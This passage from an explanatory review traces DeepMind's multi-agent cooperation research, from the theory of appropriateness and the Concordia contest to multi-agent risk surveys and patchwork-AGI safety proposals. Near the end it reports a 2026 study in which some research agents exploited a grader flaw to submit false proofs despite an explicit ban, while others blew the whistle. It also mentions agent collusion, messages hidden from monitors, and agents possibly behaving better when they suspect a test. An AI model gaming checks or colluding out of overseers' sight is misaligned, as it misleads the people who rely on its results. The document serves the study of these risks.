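A year later, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to people in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They modeled human decisions as if each person had a language model in the brain that completes familiar patterns. They defined a convention as a pattern of behavior that people repeat because of precedent, and a sanction as any expression of social approval or disapproval. A norm, in turn, is behavior that a widely shared convention of sanctioning encourages. Some norms are explicit, such as laws, while others are hard to put into words, such as how close to stand in conversation.

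The theory of appropriateness explains cooperation differently from the 2018 work on inequity aversion, in which agents cleaned the river to reduce a guilt penalty that their designers had chosen. Under the theory, people would clean the river because that is what people like them do there, and others' approval and disapproval would maintain the custom. The custom can change, sometimes quickly. Leibo and colleagues cited an experiment in which a whole group switched to a minority's convention once the minority had grown to about 25% of the group.

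They also used the theory to criticize AI alignment. In their view, societies do not need shared goals because they can settle conflicts among people who continue to disagree. Aligning AI with one set of values may mean one group imposes its values on others. They proposed that AI should instead learn what is appropriate in each setting, since a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service agent should not behave alike.

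Leibo and colleagues acknowledged that norms can also stabilize bad behavior, so an agent that follows local customs perfectly could help maintain a harmful one. They also held that a theory can be judged only by its usefulness, which makes theirs difficult to refute with any single experiment.

### Are the agents repeating what they have read?

Language models are trained on many papers about the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that cooperates in the game may be repeating that material, so its choice would reveal little about how it would act in an unfamiliar conflict. Vezhnevets and colleagues raised this objection themselves and agreed that asking a model to play the game is not a valid test. They reported that many researchers consider the experiment valid if it hides the game behind a different story with the same incentives. They still listed the problem as unsolved and thought the best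 evidence would come from comparing the model with real people in a situation that could not have influenced the model.

Disguising the game has its own problem, because superficial changes can alter what a model does, so a result from one disguised game may depend on the disguise. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play 10,000 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. They multiplied every payoff by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Cooperation rates still shifted substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, and the size of the effect depended on the language of the prompt.

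### The Concordia Contest

In late 2024, researchers from Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and several universities ran a public contest at NeurIPS using Concordia. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. All agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model with nine billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it.

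The contest used five substrates. Merchants haggled over fruit, friends chose a pub, workers decided whether to strike, and two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. In the fifth, contestants on a reality show talked and then played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Teams practiced on public scenarios, and the organizers then tested their agents on 14 new scenarios.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did significantly better than the "rational agent" baseline. Agents had particular trouble in scenarios that required persuasion or norm enforcement, which involves discouraging others from antisocial behavior. Requirements for persuasion, norm enforcement, negotiation, coordination and following conventions each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

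The estimate for persuasion is hard to interpret because the organizers assigned that label to every substrate except haggling. Part of the apparent effect may reflect other differences between haggling and the remaining four substrates.

The final round showed how much an agent's success depends on its partners. The top five agents from the main test played one another and the baseline. The agent that had led the main test chose among several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents. It came last in the final round under the contest's main rating system, although other ranking methods put it fourth of six. The winner had placed fourth in the main test. Its designer had told it to look for common ground while keeping its own expected profit in mind.

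Smith and colleagues gave several reasons to interpret the results cautiously. Some participants reported much higher scores during practice than in the final test, so their agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. Gemma sometimes failed to produce a meaningful response, which makes it hard to tell poor cooperation from poor writing. The contest also tested only one model, so its results are now best read as a record of what a small model from 2024 could do.

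### Cooperation among newer models

Many newer models cooperate readily, but they do not always adjust to the situation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, in 3,950 games. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and put zero, two or four units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund falls short of its target of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability *p*.

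If the players reach the target through equal shares, each pays 20 and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. At a risk of 10%, that average is 36, so paying is wasteful, but at 90% it is 4. Paying and not paying leave players equally well off when the risk is 50%.

In groups of copies of the same model, four of the five models contributed roughly their equal share at every risk level above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, when doing so could not benefit them. Several could correctly identify which plan had the higher average payoff at a given risk, but they barely changed their contributions. Huynh and colleagues also grouped the models with scripted partners. When those partners never contributed, the group could not reach its target and any contribution was lost, yet every model still contributed at least some of the time.

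Most of these models would have looked like good cooperators if they had been tested only with copies of themselves, a mistake Melting Pot was designed to catch. The prompt hinted at an equal split, which may have contributed to the pattern, but the pattern persisted when the researchers removed the moral wording. They had chosen models suited to running many agents at scale, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

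People respond strongly to whether they will meet a partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human players cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. Among the language models, the largest drop was from 93% to 88%, and some cooperated more with changing partners.

Models also differ in how often they cooperate. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), four leading Anthropic models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, compared with 1.5% to 6.3% for two small OpenAI models. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size or reasoning ability. Cooperation can also depend on how much an agent remembers. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time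 in a Prisoner's Dilemma with no remembered history and 25% with the longest history, while several other models stayed at or near 100% at every history length.

### What changed with language models

The Concordia Contest followed Melting Pot in separating the substrate from the background population, testing agents as residents and as visitors, and holding back scenarios until the end. But in Melting Pot, the rules of the game determine each agent's reward, while in the contest a language model scored the outcomes that the game master had described.

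Reinforcement learners and Concordia agents do not necessarily produce the same results. In *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, Dizaji (2024) built similar simulated economies with each kind of agent, and the results agreed only in part. The experiment was exploratory, and the two economies were not identical, so the differences may not come from the agents alone.

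With this change, researchers also gave up studying how agents learn to cooperate from nothing. In the apple commons of 2017, they could watch agents destroy their food supply and then learn to exclude one another, and they could relate each change in behavior to the rewards. A language model has been trained on text about overfishing, property and fairness before its first turn. Vezhnevets and colleagues hoped to use Concordia to find out when the need to share a resource leads a group to create rules for it. But if Concordia agents agree on a fishing quota, they may be copying one that people invented.

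## The 2023 merger, the people and the turn to multi-agent safety

Concordia appeared eight months after Google reorganized its AI research. On April 20, 2023, the company combined DeepMind with Google Brain, an AI team in Google Research, to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, who already ran DeepMind, became chief executive of the new unit.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI." Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described it as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In a note to staff, which Google DeepMind (2023) published the same day, Hassabis said that building more capable AI safely would require "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution." He expected the unit to produce both scientific advances and products for billions of people, but did not mention multi-agent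 research.

### Did the merger cause the move to language models?

The timing makes this plausible. Melting Pot 2.0, from 2022, tested reinforcement learners, while Concordia, from December 2023, used language models. Google Brain invented the Transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all large language models, in 2017 and later built the language models LaMDA and PaLM. DeepMind became known for reinforcement learning, according to Google DeepMind's history of the two labs.

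But language models had also become good enough by then to play a character and make plans in plain English, so the researchers might have switched anyway. DeepMind had some experience with them, since the same company history credits it with AlphaCode, which used a language model to write computer programs. Researchers outside Google were also turning to language models. The online reading list *'MARL' directory* includes 2023 papers on language models that debate one another or deceive their users.

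Staff explained their interest in multi-agent research by what models could do or might soon do. Vallinder and Hughes wrote in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2025) that language-model agents might soon act for people and companies on a large scale, and that researchers knew little about how such agents would affect one another over time. Duéñez-Guzmán gave a different reason to study groups of agents in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024). A model trained carelessly on its own output tends to lose the rare cases in its data, which limits what it can learn next. Agents that keep interacting might avoid this by generating new kinds of data.

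These sources don't settle the question. The researchers' stated reasons fit the second explanation better, but they were writing after the merger and were not explaining why Concordia began. The merger may also have made language models easier to use without being the reason the researchers used them.

### The researchers

Joel Leibo took part in this research from the first work on social dilemmas to the theory of appropriateness. The Concordia Contest paper listed him at Google DeepMind in December 2025, and *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and Du, 2026) gave a DeepMind email address for him in February 2026. That paper extends Melting Pot's approach to language models. Developers can use its method to check whether their model can resist aggressive players and still cooperate with copies of itself. Designers of shared systems can use it to predict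 what will happen when many users have agents act for them.

Alexander Vezhnevets, who worked on Melting Pot 2.0 and led the Concordia paper, was also at Google DeepMind in December 2025, according to the contest paper. Edward Hughes, who led the 2018 study of inequity aversion, was at the company's London office in 2025. That year, he and Aron Vallinder examined whether a "society" of language-model agents could develop cooperative norms over many generations.

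In the earlier work, Kevin McKee led several of the experiments with human players, Thore Graepel and Yoram Bachrach worked on the Diplomacy agents, and Allan Dafoe led the 2020 agenda.

### From cooperation to risk

When the first dilemma study came out in 2017, Business Standard reported that it had no immediate real-world application. By 2025, companies were deploying language-model agents that could use tools and communicate, and researchers were paying more attention to multi-agent safety, the study of harms that arise when many AI agents interact, even if each one seems safe alone.

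*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a broad survey of these harms published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, described three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal still get in each other's way, like two drivers who each wait for the other at a junction. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would be better for all of them, as in the social dilemmas. In collusion, agents cooperate in a way that harms others, for example by keeping prices high.

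Hammond and colleagues also identified seven factors that can contribute to any of these failures:

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not, so they can misjudge or mislead one another |
| Network effects | An error or a bad habit spreads between connected agents |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favors agents with harmful traits |
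| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents react to one another's reactions until a small disturbance becomes a large one |
| Commitment problems | Agents cannot make promises or threats that others believe |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the connections between agents |

Some of this was familiar from DeepMind's earlier experiments, such as the commitment problem in the Diplomacy agents that broke their contracts. But in those experiments, more cooperation mostly counted as success, whereas in collusion the cooperation itself causes the harm. Dafoe and colleagues had warned about pricing algorithms in 2020, and the 2025 survey includes a case study of algorithmic collusion among German gas stations.

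Collusion can be hard to detect because agents might hide messages in ordinary-looking text. It can also be hard to define. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models in simulated markets, cites work by Idowu and colleagues that lists separating harmful collusion from useful cooperation as an open problem. Melting Pot's main score would not separate the two, since a group that did well by exploiting everyone else would score highly.

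### A general intelligence made of many agents

In December 2025, five Google DeepMind researchers made a more specific argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety methods assume that one developer will build such a system and can test it before release. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argued that AGI might instead first emerge from a network of less capable agents, which they called "patchwork AGI." None of the seven researchers mentioned above was an author, but the paper cited the 2020 agenda as earlier work on the idea.

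Their argument starts from the uneven abilities of AI systems, which may solve very hard problems and fail at easy ones. Agents with different strengths can make up for one another's weaknesses. To write a financial analysis, for example, a coordinating agent could have a second agent find news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth run calculations on them. The coordinator would then combine the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

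Tomašev and colleagues expected businesses to build such networks because using the most powerful model for every task is too expensive. Specialized agents might be slightly cheaper even if that model's price fell. Shared technical standards already let agents find tools and delegate tasks to one another. Networks would grow slowly if connecting agents remained costly, but they might grow faster than anyone could build safeguards for them if it became almost free.

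A network of agents could reach general intelligence without anyone noticing. A developer can test a single model, but a network may have no owner or release date, and people may do some of the work inside it. Tomašev and colleagues proposed monitoring whether groups of agents regularly solve tasks across many fields that no member can solve alone. They also warned that responsibility may be hard to trace when many agents contribute to one result.

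The argument weakens if a single model acquires all the necessary skills, since nobody would then need a network to reach general intelligence. But Tomašev and colleagues noted that several AGI-level systems might need similar oversight if they interacted.

They proposed four layers of defense: the design of the markets where agents trade, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The first layer would keep agents in a controlled environment, separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information only through approved channels, and a person would check their code, payments and messages before these affected the real world.

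This approach resembles what the 2020 agenda called institutions, because it changes the rules under which agents interact and does not rely only on their motives. One drawback is that human checks would slow down agents that companies use partly for their speed. The layers also need to fail independently, so that one can catch what another misses. If the monitoring system ran on the same model as the agents, one weakness could disable both.

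### The 2026 funding call

On June 11, 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners offered up to $10 million for research on these problems. The partners were Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) listed four priorities:

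- **Sandboxes and testbeds:** realistic environments, such as virtual marketplaces, for testing groups of agents.
- **The science of agent networks:** how abilities emerge in groups, how networks fail and how to detect dangerous changes.
- **Agent infrastructure:** stress tests of the systems that agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments.
- **Oversight and control:** ways to monitor agents already in use and limit the harm they cause together.

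The company wrote that it had spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe, and that most safety evaluations still test models in isolation. That account omits the company's own decade of experiments with groups of agents. Melting Pot had tested such groups since 2021, though it measured their scores rather than whether they were safe to release.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, lists three papers that inspired it: *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, *Distributional AGI Safety*, and ARIA's "Scaling Trust," which argues for systems that let agents make secure contracts without an intermediary. Grants last one or two years and provide up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and up to $1 million for more ambitious ones. Companies cannot lead projects, and reviewers consider whether commercial interests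 would leave the problem unsolved.

The whole sum would pay for ten of the largest grants. Applications closed on August 8, and the organizers planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026.

### One hundred agents and a shared library

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five co-authors at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They had wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates and had not planned to study cheating, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

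The researchers asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, which ranged from easy exercises to open questions. Every agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had the same core instructions, but each had its own mathematical persona. The agents could post on a public board, message one another and read a shared library, which stored every proof that an automatic grader accepted. Once the grader had accepted a proof, no other agent could claim that problem. The instructions banned cheating and threatened cheaters with zero credit, but only the grader enforced the ban.

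In just under an hour, the agents properly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader, and others learned the method from its proofs in the library. Over the next 27 minutes, they submitted false proofs for all 34 remaining problems. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw and ignored the rules |
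| Converts | 5% | Began honestly, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Of all the agents, 14% cheated. Among those that noticed the cheating, 24 objected and 14 did not, but the cheaters used up the remaining problems in less than half an hour. Honest work was slow, and every false proof left fewer problems for the others. One agent that switched to cheating had seen others cheat without any penalty and decided that the threat of zero credit "now appears to be a bluff". Another had tried to compete through mathematics alone but switched after a cheater claimed a problem first, according to the technology site tbreak.

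*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this kind of imitation experimentally. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), the experiments involved 20,111 agents, and 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work.

Nobody had told the whistleblowers in Paglieri's study to police the other agents. They checked the library, warned their peers, organized a boycott and suggested better ways to verify proofs. One confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it, reported it and quit. Their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run, and the whistleblowers could not delete false proofs or punish cheaters. One whistleblower guessed that the researchers had planted the open problems to test for cheating, so some of the agents may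 have behaved better because they suspected a test.

Paglieri and colleagues interpreted the results through the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. They treated the library as a commons that the false proofs had polluted. On this view, a group needs ways to agree on its rules, settle disputes and punish violations, starting with mild penalties. The agents had none of these, and the researchers called the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity."

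Agents in the 2017 apple commons could remove one another from the game but could not talk. The Gemini agents could warn and persuade one another, but a cheater lost nothing by ignoring the others. Paglieri and colleagues argued that fixing the grader would not be enough, because agents would keep looking for flaws and could find them faster than people could fix them.

The Next Web concluded that cutting off communication would have removed the agents' means of detecting fraud without preventing the cheating. The point about detection is convincing, since the whistleblowers found the false proofs in the library. The point about prevention is doubtful because, although the first agent could still have cheated without the library, the others would have had to find the flaw themselves.

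The same four groups appeared in independent runs, so the split was not a one-time accident, although every agent used the same model. The case for Ostrom's remedies is less direct because the agents never had a chance to use them. Penalties can also reduce agents' rewards, as fines did in the 2018 Harvest game.
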